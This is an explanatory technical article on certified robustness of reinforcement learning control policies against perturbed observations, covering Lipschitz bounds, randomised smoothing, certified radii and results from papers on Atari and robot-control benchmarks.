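# Certified bounds on how sensitive a learned control policy is to perturbed observations: randomised smoothing, loss regularisation and Lipschitz networks

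## What does it mean to bound a policy's sensitivity?

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands for it. In reinforcement learning, a computer improves this rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, and the rule is now usually a neural network. A change in the measurements that a human operator would ignore can make such a network reverse its command. Sensor noise or a person with access to the sensor feed can cause such a change. Researchers have made trained policies fail in this way since 2017, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists perturbed observations among the most studied attacks in the field. Research on certified robustness aims to prove that the command, or the outcome of acting on it, will change by no more than a known limit when the measurements shift by up to a stated amount.

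### Policy, action and return on a pendulum

The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, a standard simulation for testing learning algorithms, models a pendulum with a small motor at its pivot. At every time step, the policy receives an observation made up of three numbers: the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle, and its angular velocity. The policy maps this observation to an action, here a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres. This torque is too weak to lift the pendulum straight up from rest, so a good policy rocks it back and forth until it has enough speed to reach the top.

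After each step the simulation gives a reward of −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²), where θ is the angle away from upright, ω the angular velocity and u the torque. The best possible reward is zero, when the pendulum is upright and still with zero torque. An episode lasts 200 steps, and its total reward is the return. A pendulum that hangs still at the bottom receives about −9.9 per step, for a return of roughly −1,970. Many formulations also discount future rewards, multiplying one received t steps later by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1.

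A policy's value function gives the expected return from a state onwards when the controller follows that policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the Q-function as the expected return after taking a particular action in that state and following the policy from then on. What can be certified depends partly on what the network outputs. If the pendulum's motor had only three settings (full left, off, full right), a network could estimate a Q-value for each setting from an observation, and the policy would pick the setting with the highest one. With a continuously adjustable motor, the network more often outputs the torque itself, or a probability distribution from which the controller draws it.

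The pendulum also shows where sharp reactions come from. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) uses a version with the torque limited to ±1 newton metre, and points out that its optimal policy has sharp decision boundaries, where the motor switches from pushing one way to pushing the other. This is correct when the measurements are perfect. But with a small error in the measured angle or speed, the policy may land on the wrong side of a boundary and push the pendulum away from the target, so the study also trains networks that cannot switch so abruptly.

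### Who perturbs what, and by how much

The usual formal model comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). An adversary replaces the true state s with another state from an allowed set B(s). The policy acts on the false state, but the environment moves on from the true one. If the angle sensor is three degrees off, the policy chooses the wrong torque, but gravity still acts on the real angle. A heavier pendulum or a gust of wind is a different problem, studied as robust Markov decision processes. The model is useful even when there is no real attacker, because a guarantee against the worst choice in B(s) also covers any sensor noise that stays inside B(s). Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it will sometimes fall outside.

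The set B(s) is normally a ball around the true observation, and its shape depends on how one measures size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single number. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, illustrates the difference in two dimensions, where the ℓ2 ball is a circle and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. For the same radius in d dimensions, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie √d times as far from the centre as the surface of the ℓ2 ball. This factor is about 1.7 for the pendulum's three numbers but 84 for a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, so a certificate in one norm can be nearly useless in the other. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) assumes an ℓ∞ ball, as does most work on robust training, whereas proofs based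 on Gaussian noise fit the ℓ2 ball most naturally. The effect of a given radius also depends on the units. The pendulum's cosine runs from −1 to 1 and its velocity from −8 to 8, so a single radius for both allows a much larger relative error in the cosine.

A bound must also specify how the limit on perturbations applies over time. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, let the adversary add a perturbation of ℓ2 size up to ε at every step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead give it a total budget B for the whole episode, so that √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B, where δₜ is the perturbation at step t. Their adversary is also adaptive, meaning that it can choose each perturbation based on what has happened so far in the episode. In Pong, for example, it could save its budget for when the ball is close to the paddle.

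The two conventions produce similar-looking numbers that are not comparable. A steady perturbation of size ε over the pendulum's 200 steps uses a total budget of about 14ε. A certificate for a total budget of 1 therefore covers a steady error of only 0.07 per step, although it also covers a single error of size 1 at the worst possible moment. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the total budget to general p-norms, but only for finite p, which excludes the ℓ∞ case standard in robust training.

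### The Lipschitz constant

The most compact measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant. For a policy π it is the smallest number L such that

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of observations x and y. If L is 4, a perturbation of size 0.1 moves the torque by at most 0.4 newton metres, wherever the pendulum is. If instead the torque swings from −1 to +1 while the observation changes by 0.01, L is at least 200, and an ideal switch between the two values has no finite Lipschitz constant at all.

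This is the global constant, which equals the policy's steepness at the steepest place in the whole input space. For example, if a pendulum policy is almost flat except along one steep line, its global constant is the steepness at that line. A local Lipschitz constant restricts x and y to some region, such as a small ball around one observation. It can be far smaller than the global one, but a guarantee built on it holds only in that region.

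Nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly for networks of realistic size. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proves that computing it is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The alternative is to find lower and upper bounds on the constant and tighten them.

A lower bound is easy to get by taking any two observations and dividing the change in output by the change in input. An upper bound must hold for all observations, and the simplest way to get one is to multiply together the largest amplification of each layer. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, show that the two bounds can be far apart. They trained a small classifier on two-dimensional data and found a greatest slope of 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over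 a million points spread densely across the domain. The layer-by-layer upper bound was 389.1. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the lower and upper bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound better reflects how a network behaves, and their dense sampling supports this. But the lower bound cannot support a guarantee, because sampling can miss the steepest places. Even in the toy example, the training points missed a place about 6 per cent steeper, and in an observation space with thousands of dimensions no sample comes close to covering the space. An upper bound of 389.1 may be crude, but it is a Lipschitz bound in the strict sense, so no perturbation anywhere can violate it.

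### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An adversarial attack is a systematic search for damaging perturbations. Barbara and colleagues distinguish two versions. The more ambitious one looks for a whole sequence of perturbations that minimises the return. Gradient methods can do this only if the attacker knows the dynamics and the reward and can differentiate both. The simpler one looks at each step for the perturbation that changes the action most, ignoring the effect on later reward.

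If the simpler search finds a perturbation of size 0.1 that changes the torque by 0.9, this proves that the Lipschitz constant is at least 9. The constant could still be much larger, say 900, if the search got stuck before finding a worse perturbation. For the return, the direction is reversed, and an attack gives an upper bound on the worst case. An attack that reduces the pendulum's return to −1,200 shows that the worst case is −1,200 or lower, and only a proof can establish a value that the return never falls below.

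Adversarial training runs such attacks during learning, so the policy trains on perturbed observations, but only those found by one search procedure. Barbara and colleagues write that the method "only certifies a lower bound on a policy's robustness". This wording is easy to misread, because a successful attack gives a lower bound on the policy's sensitivity, not its robustness. Adversarial training on its own provides no certificate, because it gives no bound for perturbations that the search never tried.

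Defences that withstand one attack have often failed against a stronger one. In image classification, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used stronger searches to cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero. A year later Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, judged that most papers proposing defences are soon shown to be wrong. The same happened in reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used reinforcement learning to train the adversary itself. On simulated walking robots, earlier attacks considered strong had made the robot stop, leaving it with a small positive reward. The learned adversary made it run the wrong way and collect a large negative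 reward, and also lowered the reward of policies trained to be robust. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work in which state-of-the-art robust agents for Atari games still failed against perturbation directions that do not depend on the policy under attack.

An adversarially trained policy may still be robust. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, exact verification can certify high robustness for image classifiers trained with strong empirical defences, provided the network is small enough. In such cases, training produces a network for which a certificate exists, and verification supplies it.

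### Output, action or return

A certificate can concern three different things, and papers on "certified" reinforcement learning do not all mean the same one.

A bound can limit how far a network's output moves when its observations are perturbed, as a Lipschitz bound does for the pendulum's torque. It can also limit changes in Q-values, but these are the network's own estimates of future reward, so proving that they are stable does not by itself guarantee the reward the policy earns. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier certified defence for deep Q-networks.

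A bound can also establish that the chosen action stays the same, which makes sense when the policy picks from a short list. Suppose the best of the three motor settings has an estimated Q-value of −150 and the second best −152, and each estimate changes by at most 10 times the size of the perturbation. A perturbation of size ε can lower the higher value by 10ε and raise the other by 10ε, so their order stays the same as long as 20ε is less than 2. The certified radius at this observation is therefore 0.1. This kind of guarantee is of little use for a continuously adjustable torque, because almost any perturbation changes the torque slightly.

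The return is usually what matters, and a return certificate gives a lower bound on it that holds under every allowed perturbation. The bound may apply to the expected return, a percentile of the return, or the lowest return that can occur, and Wu and colleagues compute versions of each. A proof that every action in an episode stays the same also certifies the return. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, if that proof fails at even one step, it no longer gives a useful bound on the return. Requiring every action to stay the same is a harsh standard, since many actions hardly affect the return. In Pong, for example, small paddle movements do no harm while the ball is at the far end of the court.

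Small changes in action can also do great harm. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that perturbations compound along a trajectory, since each wrong action changes the state in which the next decision is made. In an example from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, an agent on a grid follows a policy stored in a table rather than a neural network. The policy is optimal when its observations are correct, but its route to the target runs past several traps. An adversary that can only shift the observed position to a neighbouring cell makes the agent step into a trap repeatedly. Smoother function approximation would not have helped, because the problem is the choice of route.

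### How much a proof covers

Li and colleagues, in their survey, divide certification methods into deterministic ones, which never certify a vulnerable input, and probabilistic ones, which may do so with a small stated probability, such as 0.1 per cent. This is the chance that the method's random samples give a misleading estimate of an average, not the fraction of perturbations that violate the certified bound. Certifying each of the pendulum's 200 steps separately at 99.9 per cent confidence guarantees only 80 per cent confidence that all 200 certificates are correct, because the error probabilities add up.

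A proof may also cover every possible input, as a global Lipschitz bound does, or only the inputs tested. A certified radius applies to a single observation, so a policy with large radii at a thousand recorded observations may have a radius of zero at the next. Wu and colleagues found that in Pong the radius rises and falls periodically during a game, so an average over recorded frames hides the moments when the policy is most vulnerable. Unless the method is exact, a missing certificate may mean either that the policy is vulnerable at that observation or that the proof technique was too loose to show that it is not.

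Three families of methods aim to provide these kinds of bounds. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the observation and certifies the resulting average or distribution of outputs. Loss regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises sensitivity to perturbations. Lipschitz networks use an architecture that satisfies a chosen Lipschitz bound for every setting of the weights. Barbara and colleagues group smoothing and loss regularisation together, as methods with a certified upper bound that limit a policy's sensitivity "during the training process". In a 2026 paper, Li and colleagues instead class both regularisation and adversarial training as empirical defences. The methods they list as certifying are several forms of smoothing and one technique that computes guaranteed lower bounds on Q-values by passing intervals of possible inputs through the network's layers. Which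 description fits a given method depends on the inequality proved for it, and on whether that inequality applies to the network during training, the finished network, or the finished network with noise added to its input.

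## How does random noise bound the sensitivity of a single decision?

Randomised smoothing works on a trained policy without changing its weights. At each step the controller adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies of the observation, runs the network on all of them and acts on the average output. A small perturbation has little effect on this average, because the noisy copies of the true and perturbed observations come from almost the same region. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used the idea in 2019 to certify image classifiers, and Wu and colleagues adapted it to policies that choose actions by their Q-values. The proof uses only the size of the noise and the range of the network's output.

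### Why averaging limits the slope

Take any function f that maps an observation to a value between a and b. It may be a network with an enormous Lipschitz constant, or even a function with jumps. Its smoothed version is the average

f̃(x) = E[f(x + Δ)], with Δ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Moving x slides the bell curve of the noise along, while f stays where it is. The slope of f̃ therefore depends on the slope of the bell curve, which has a simple formula, and never on the slope of f, which may be infinite. In the direction of a vector u of length 1, the slope is

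u·∇f̃(x) = E[f(x + Δ)(u·Δ)] / σ².

Here u·Δ is the component of the noise along u, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. If f always lies between −M and M, the slope is at most M√(2/π)/σ.

Wu and colleagues apply this to a Q-network with outputs between V_min and V_max, and publish the Lipschitz bound

L = ((V_max − V_min)/σ) · √(2/π).

This is correct but twice as large as it needs to be. The noise averages to zero, so adding a constant to f does not change the slope of f̃. Subtracting the midpoint of the range first leaves outputs between −R/2 and R/2, where R is the width of the range. M is then R/2, and the bound falls to

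L = R / (σ√(2π)), or about 0.4R/σ.

No smaller constant works for every function. A function that equals a on one side of a plane and b on the other has the smoothed version a + RΦ(z/σ), where z is the signed distance from the plane and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The slope of this smoothed version at the plane is exactly R/(σ√(2π)).

The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, d, which is why smoothing can handle images. The typical length of the noise still grows with d, as σ√d. On a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, the network therefore has to work with observations displaced by about 84σ to obtain a guarantee about displacements of the order of σ.

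### Continuous actions

The same bound applies to a motor command, as long as the command has limits. The pendulum's torque runs from −2 to 2 newton metres, so R is 4. With σ = 0.1, the averaged torque has a Lipschitz bound of about 16, so a perturbation of length 0.01 changes the averaged torque by at most 0.16 newton metres. This holds even if the original policy switches abruptly from full left to full right. The smoothed policy changes gradually over a band about 0.4 wide around the switching line, where it applies a weaker torque than the original policy.

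For a robot with several motors, the bound applies to each command separately. To bound the Euclidean length of the change in the vector of commands, R becomes the diagonal of the box of allowed commands. For six motors with commands between −1 and 1, the diagonal is about 4.9, and with σ = 0.2 the Lipschitz bound is 9.8. A network with unlimited outputs has no such bound unless its outputs are clipped.

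Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, use the median of the noisy outputs in place of the mean, because a few extreme samples hardly affect it. Their guarantee has a different form. If a perturbation has length at most ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the unperturbed outputs,

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the network's torque hardly varies when noise is added to an observation, the interval is narrow and the guarantee is strong. If half the noisy copies produce a torque of −2 and half produce +2, the interval covers the whole range of torques.

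Median smoothing leaves an ideal switch between two commands unchanged, because on either side of the switching plane more than half of the noisy copies fall on that same side. The command still jumps at the plane, so the median has no Lipschitz bound that holds everywhere. Averaging removes the jump. A global limit on how fast the command can change therefore requires the mean, with the drawback that it also produces intermediate commands.

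### The certified radius of a discrete action

For a policy that picks from a short list of actions, the Lipschitz bound L on the smoothed Q-values gives a certified radius of g/(2L), where g is the gap between the two best values. But L is the steepest slope that any smoothed function could have, and a function whose average is close to the top of its range cannot be that steep. If an output between 0 and 1 averages 0.99 over the noise, it must be close to 1 at almost all nearby observations, so the average can only fall slowly at first as the observation is perturbed.

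Sun and colleagues write out the proof that turns this into a better bound, following earlier work on image classifiers by Salman and colleagues. Among all functions between 0 and 1 whose average at x is p, the one with the steepest smoothed version is again a switch, placed so that the noise lands on the high side with probability p. Any other function has some of its high values less far along the direction of travel. Moving those values further along while keeping the average at p makes the slope larger, so that function is not the steepest. For the switch, f̃ equals Φ(z/σ), so Φ⁻¹(f̃) changes by exactly 1/σ per unit of distance, and for any other function it changes by no more than that. The quantity σΦ⁻¹(f̃(x)) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any network.

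Let q1 and q2 be the smoothed values of the best action and the runner-up, rescaled so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1. A perturbation δ lowers σΦ⁻¹(q1) by at most ‖δ‖ and raises σΦ⁻¹(q2) by at most ‖δ‖. To make the runner-up win, it has to close the whole gap between them, so the chosen action stays the same within the certified radius of Wu and colleagues,

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(q2)).

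For q1 = 0.6 and q2 = 0.5, Φ⁻¹ gives 0.253 and 0, so r is 0.127σ. The Lipschitz constant alone gives a radius almost as large, 0.125σ. The difference is larger when q1 and q2 are near the ends of the range. For q1 = 0.95 and q2 = 0.05, r is 1.64σ, compared with 1.13σ from the Lipschitz constant alone.

More noise does not always help, because averaging over a wider region brings the values of the two actions closer together even as the factor σ grows. Wu and colleagues conclude that the best σ depends on both the environment and how the network was trained.

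### Estimating the average

The controller cannot compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so it estimates it from m samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. For values between 0 and 1, the estimate is too high by more than √(ln(1/α)/(2m)) with probability at most α, and too low by more than that with probability at most α. Wu and colleagues use 10,000 samples and α = 0.05, which gives a margin of 0.012. To avoid overstating the radius, they subtract the margin from q1 and add it to q2. In the example, q1 becomes 0.588, q2 becomes 0.512, and the radius shrinks from 0.127σ to 0.096σ. Each correction has at most a 5 per cent chance of being too small, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

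With only 100 samples, the margin would be 0.122. The correction would reverse the order of the two values, to 0.478 and 0.622, so there would be no certificate. A positive radius requires the uncorrected values to differ by more than twice the margin, which is 2.4 per cent of the range for 10,000 samples and 24 per cent for 100.

This assumes that the outputs stay between V_min and V_max. A classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1 by definition, but a Q-network's outputs have no such limits. Wu and colleagues run the policy, record its Q-values and use the lowest and highest as V_min and V_max. They clip every output to this range before averaging, which makes the assumption true for any observation, including those the recorded runs never reached. If the range is too narrow, clipping removes information about which action is better and the policy may play worse, but its certificate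 remains valid.

Sun and colleagues argue that the true range may be much wider than the estimate, which would make the certified radius too large. This is true of their version of the formula, which averages the raw outputs, but not of the algorithm that Wu and colleagues specify, which averages clipped outputs. They also complain, correctly, that the radius depends heavily on the width of the range. If the two best actions have average values of 3 and −3, with σ = 0.1 and 100 samples, a range from −10 to 10 gives a radius of 0.007, and one from −3.5 to 3.5 gives 0.086.

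A wide range weakens the certificate so much because the Q-values of different actions in the same state are usually close together. They are close because each includes all future reward, and a policy can often correct a poor action one step later. For example, if two pendulum actions have smoothed values of −150 and −152, and the network's values range from −2,000 to 0, the rescaled values are 0.925 and 0.924. Even with exact averages, the radius would be only 0.0035σ, and certifying any positive radius would take about 6 million samples.

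Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by taking a vote. They calculate the share of noisy copies of the observation on which each action has the highest Q-value, and use these shares in place of q1 and q2 in the formula. The shares always lie between 0 and 1, so nobody has to estimate a range. If one action has a value of −150 and the other −152 on every noisy copy, the shares are 1 and 0, and the small difference in value no longer matters. But the vote ignores how much better one action is than another. An action that is better by 1 point on 60 per cent of the copies and worse by 100 points on the rest wins the vote but has the lower average value.

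### One stable action or a stable distribution

The certified radius applies to a policy that averages, or counts votes, over many noisy copies of the observation at every step. Wu and colleagues also define a policy that adds a single noise vector to the observation and takes the action the network then chooses. This policy needs one network evaluation per step, whereas the averaging policy needs 10,000 in their experiments.

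When a policy acts on a single noisy copy of the observation, a small perturbation changes the probability of each action only slightly. The noisy observations with and without a perturbation δ come from two overlapping bell curves, and the probability of any outcome can differ between them by at most 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1. A perturbation of length 0.1σ thus shifts the probability of any action by at most 4 percentage points. The action itself can vary even without a perturbation. If the network chooses one action on 60 per cent of noisy copies and another on 40 per cent, two draws at the same observation disagree 48 per cent of the time. A bound on these probabilities is useful for certifying the average outcome of many episodes, but an operator cannot use it to predict the controller's next action.

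The averaging policy is not perfectly steady either, because the theorem applies to the exact average and the controller only has an estimate. Near the edge of the certified radius, the exact values of the two best actions may be almost equal at the perturbed observation, so sampling error can still change which one the controller chooses. Classifiers usually handle this by abstaining when the result is too close, but a controller has to act at every step. The policy of Wu and colleagues takes the action with the highest estimated value whether or not it has a certificate.

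Neither kind of smoothing gives any guarantee about the original network. The original may choose a different action in a region near the current observation that is too small to affect the average, and a perturbation could push the observation into that region. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains agents to reach their goals along shared routes, smoothing at σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate without any attack to about 65 per cent for every training method. The paper therefore deploys the unsmoothed policies and reports the certified radii as a "smoothness sanity check". The radii may well indicate which training method gives smoother networks, but the deployed policies have no certificate.

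### Certified radii in Atari games

Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods on the Atari games Pong and Freeway, a pole-balancing task and a highway driving simulator. One method, CARRL, picks the action with the highest proved lower bound on its Q-value. It only works with small observations, so they left it out of the Atari tests. For those tests, they scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and averaged the radii over ten episodes of 500 steps.

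In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, RADIAL had the largest certified radius at every noise level up to σ = 1.0. Two versions of SA-MDP came next. Both methods add a term to the training loss that penalises sensitivity. Standard training, training on noisy observations and adversarial training all gave small radii, and increasing the noise did not enlarge them. In Pong, the version of SA-MDP that uses convex relaxation, a way of bounding a network's outputs, was the most certifiable.

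The ranking on Freeway depends on the noise level. RADIAL's radius peaks at 1.6 for σ = 1.0 and then declines, while SA-MDP's keeps growing and exceeds 2.0 at σ = 4.0. With 10,000 samples, RADIAL's peak radius of 1.6σ is only possible if the two best smoothed values are at least four fifths of the clipping range apart. Q-values in the same state are normally much closer, which suggests that the clipping range was narrow.

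Noise with a standard deviation of 4.0, four times the difference between black and white, leaves hardly any detail of the traffic in a single frame. Yet Wu and colleagues found that the scores of RADIAL and SA-MDP on Freeway did not drop under it. They describe Freeway as the more stable game. A player can also score in Freeway by walking straight ahead and ignoring the cars, and a policy that ignores its observation has an unlimited certified radius. Sun and colleagues smoothed four differently trained Freeway agents with σ = 0.1, and all four scored 22.2, compared with 30 to 34 without noise, so the agents were probably all doing the same simple thing under noise. A large certified radius on Freeway may therefore be partly due to how little the policy needs to see.

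Pong tolerates less noise, and Wu and colleagues recommend a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 for almost all training methods. The certified radius rises and falls periodically as the ball moves. It is small while the ball flies towards the opponent, grows as the ball returns, and is largest when the agent has to hit it. It drops sharply after a point is scored, because there is no ball on the screen. When the choice of paddle movement hardly matters, the Q-values are almost equal and a tiny perturbation can change the action, so a low certified radius in Pong is often harmless.

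On the pole-balancing task, where an observation is only four numbers, even the standard network tolerated noise well. All methods performed similarly at small σ, and CARRL outperformed the others as the noise increased.

### The cost in ordinary reward

A network trained on clean observations usually performs worse on noisy ones, and averaging many poor decisions does not correct them. Sun and colleagues measured this drop on three Atari games, Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, scaling scores so that a standard deep Q-network without noise gets 1. Smoothing reduced the standard network's score to 0.42. RADIAL fell from 0.93 to 0.31 and SA-MDP from 0.95 to 0.35, so training for robustness to small perturbations did not prepare the agents for noise. In Pong, every robustly trained agent lost every point once smoothed.

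These figures exaggerate the problem for Pong. Sun and colleagues used σ = 0.1 there, at least three times the level that Wu and colleagues recommend, so a collapse would be expected from the earlier results. Less noise would have preserved more of the score but allowed only smaller certified radii. The two papers report conflicting results on Freeway. Sun and colleagues found that RADIAL's score fell by about a third at σ = 0.1, whereas Wu and colleagues found no loss even at σ = 4.0. Wu and colleagues stopped episodes after 500 steps, which may explain the difference because it leaves less time for skilful and simple play to diverge, but neither paper tests this.

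Smoothing lowers scores less in continuous control. Sun and colleagues trained policies for two simulated robots, Walker and Hopper, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and then smoothed the policies. At σ = 0.2, the standard policy's average score fell from 0.87 to 0.78. The robustly trained policies mostly lost a similar amount or less, and one improved slightly.

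### Training for the noise

The obvious remedy is to add noise during training. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) say in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that this noise should match the noise used for smoothing. For their noise-trained agents, Wu and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 0.005 because it worked best against attacks, but the smoothing noise on Freeway was up to 200 times as large. The small radii of these agents are therefore weak evidence of what matched training can achieve.

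Sun and colleagues' agent for discrete actions, S-DQN, places a denoising network in front of an already trained Q-network. Training adds Gaussian noise to each observation and adjusts only the denoiser. The loss has two parts. One measures how closely the denoiser's output matches the clean observation. The other compares the Q-value of the denoised observation with a target that the Q-network computes from the clean next observation, so that the denoiser learns to preserve the details that matter for the game. When the agent plays, it adds noise to many copies of the observation, denoises each one and takes the vote described above. The certificate still applies because the theorem holds for any function of the noisy observation, including a denoiser followed by a Q-network.

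The following scores from Sun and colleagues are averages over the three Atari games. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05.

| Agent | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-network | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Standard Q-network, smoothed without further training | 0.424 | 0.000 |
| S-DQN built on the standard Q-network | 0.989 | 0.377 |
| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.210 |
| RADIAL, smoothed without further training | 0.310 | 0.240 |
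| S-DQN built on RADIAL | 0.929 | 0.735 |

The denoiser recovers nearly all of the ordinary reward, and combining it with RADIAL gives by far the best result under attack. Each score comes from only five episodes, but the small sample can't explain differences this large.

Sun and colleagues developed the attack used to obtain these figures. Wu and colleagues had tested smoothed agents with projected gradient descent, which changes the observation step by step in the direction that most harms the chosen action. The ordinary version computes this direction at the observation without noise, although a smoothed agent's network receives only noisy observations. Sun and colleagues add the same kind of noise that the agent uses before each computation. Against S-DQN, the ordinary attack reduced the reward by 24 per cent on average and the new one by 62 per cent. In RoadRunner, the score dropped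 from 47,480 to 17,740 under the ordinary attack and to zero under the new one.

Earlier tests therefore made smoothed Q-networks look more robust than they were. Their certificates still hold against any attack within the certified radius. For the PPO policies, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of attack.

The robustness in the table also far exceeds what S-DQN can certify. Its average certified radius in Pong, when built on RADIAL, is 0.104. Spread evenly over an 84 by 84 pixel image, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel by 0.0012, about a third of a grey level out of 255. The attack may change each pixel by nearly 13 grey levels, so its perturbation can be about 40 times as long as the certified radius. The score of 0.735 is an experimental result against one strong attack.

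Sun and colleagues also report larger certified radii for S-DQN than for earlier agents smoothed by averaging Q-values. With that earlier method, RADIAL and the standard network had a radius of zero in all three games. Sun and colleagues used 100 samples for every agent because they considered 10,000 impractical during play. As shown above, averaged Q-values then need a gap of 24 per cent of the range to certify any radius, so the zeros partly reflect the sample size. S-DQN takes a vote instead, and even a unanimous vote of 100 samples can certify no more than 1.16σ. The version of S-DQN built on RADIAL reached between 90 and 99 per cent of this limit. It could probably certify more with more samples, up to 2.25σ for a unanimous vote of 10,000.

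For continuous actions, the same paper proposes S-PPO, which has no denoiser because PPO policies tolerate noise better. The smoothed policy takes the median of the network's outputs over several noisy copies of the observation. This policy collects the training experience, and the training loss is defined in terms of it. Built on standard PPO, S-PPO scored 0.93 without attack, compared with 0.87 for the policy trained without noise. Its worst score over four attacks was 0.23, compared with 0.13 for that policy. With the PPO version of SA-MDP as the base, the worst score rose from 0.27 to 0.60. Training with noise did not always improve the score without attack, which fell from 0.90 to 0.75 when S-PPO was applied to WocaR, a method that trains against an estimate of the worst-case reward.

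To compare guarantees for continuous actions, Sun and colleagues take the interval guaranteed to contain the perturbed median action and divide its width by twice the size of the perturbation. The result resembles a Lipschitz bound, averaged over the states the robot visits. On Walker, training with noise reduced it from 5.0 to 2.9 for standard PPO and from 2.2 to 1.4 for the PPO version of SA-MDP. Sun and colleagues report that S-PPO improves on its counterparts in this measure, but for RADIAL on Walker the value rose from 8.0 to 8.7. Walker has six motors with commands between −1 and 1, so at the same noise level the mean action would satisfy a bound of 9.8 in every state without any special training. The trained medians do better than this on average, but the measure doesn't limit how sensitive they can be in a single state.

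Both agents learn to perform well under noise, but neither is trained to have a large certified radius. Wang and colleagues' method, CAMP, adds a term to the loss of a Q-network that rewards a larger certified radius at individual steps. Because this term can make the network overestimate its Q-values, CAMP trains two networks. A reference network learns Q-values in the normal way, and a policy network learns to choose the same actions while the extra term enlarges its radii. The method works only with discrete actions. Wang and colleagues report up to twice the certified expected return of policies trained with noise alone. That return is measured over whole episodes, in which each noisy decision also affects what the policy observes next.

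## What can random noise guarantee about a whole episode?

A policy that adds fresh noise to each observation acts unpredictably, but its returns over many episodes follow a fixed distribution. Kumar and colleagues call this method policy smoothing and prove a limit on how far an adversary can shift that distribution. The proof allows individual actions to change under attack, so it needs no certificate for any single step. It also makes no assumptions about the network or the environment.

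The basic result concerns an event that either happens in an episode or does not, such as the return exceeding a threshold. Suppose it happens with probability p when nobody attacks. If the adversary has a total ℓ2 budget of B for the episode, the event still happens with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

### Why the certificate for classifiers does not carry over

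The noise vectors of all H steps in an episode, joined end to end, form a single Gaussian vector, and the perturbations form a single shift of length at most B. If the adversary fixed all its perturbations before the episode, the episode could be treated as one long input and the theorem for image classifiers would apply directly. That theorem compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape whose centres are at most B apart.

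The classifier proof fails against an adaptive adversary, as Kumar and colleagues show with a two-step episode. Suppose each observation is a single number, and the policy pushes right when the first noisy observation is positive and left when it is negative. The adversary can infer something about the first noise value from the push, then shift the second observation up after a push to the right and down after a push to the left. On a plot of the two noisy observations, the right half of the bell curve has moved up and the left half has moved down. The classifier proof assumes a single shift of the whole curve, which cannot produce this shape.

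The adversary's one limitation is that it must choose each perturbation before the policy draws the noise for that step. The guarantee therefore does not hold if an attacker can predict the controller's random numbers.

### Reducing every adversary to a single shift

The proof applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart, to the distributions of complete episodes with and without the attack. The lemma implies that, among all events with probability p in the unattacked episodes, the one that becomes least likely under attack consists of the episodes with the lowest ratio of attacked to unattacked probability density. This set can have a very complicated shape when the adversary is adaptive, so Kumar and colleagues simplify the adversary in stages.

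The first step is to remove any randomness from the adversary's choices. If the adversary picks a perturbation at random, at least one possible perturbation makes the policy no more likely to succeed than the random choice does on average. Always using that perturbation gives an adversary at least as strong. Repeating this at every step leaves a deterministic adversary, whose perturbations depend only on what has happened so far.

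Next, they let the adversary use any unused budget at the last step. After perturbations of lengths ‖ε₁‖, ‖ε₂‖ and so on, the adversary has √(B² − ‖ε₁‖² − ‖ε₂‖² − …) left. Using it can only lower the worst-case probability.

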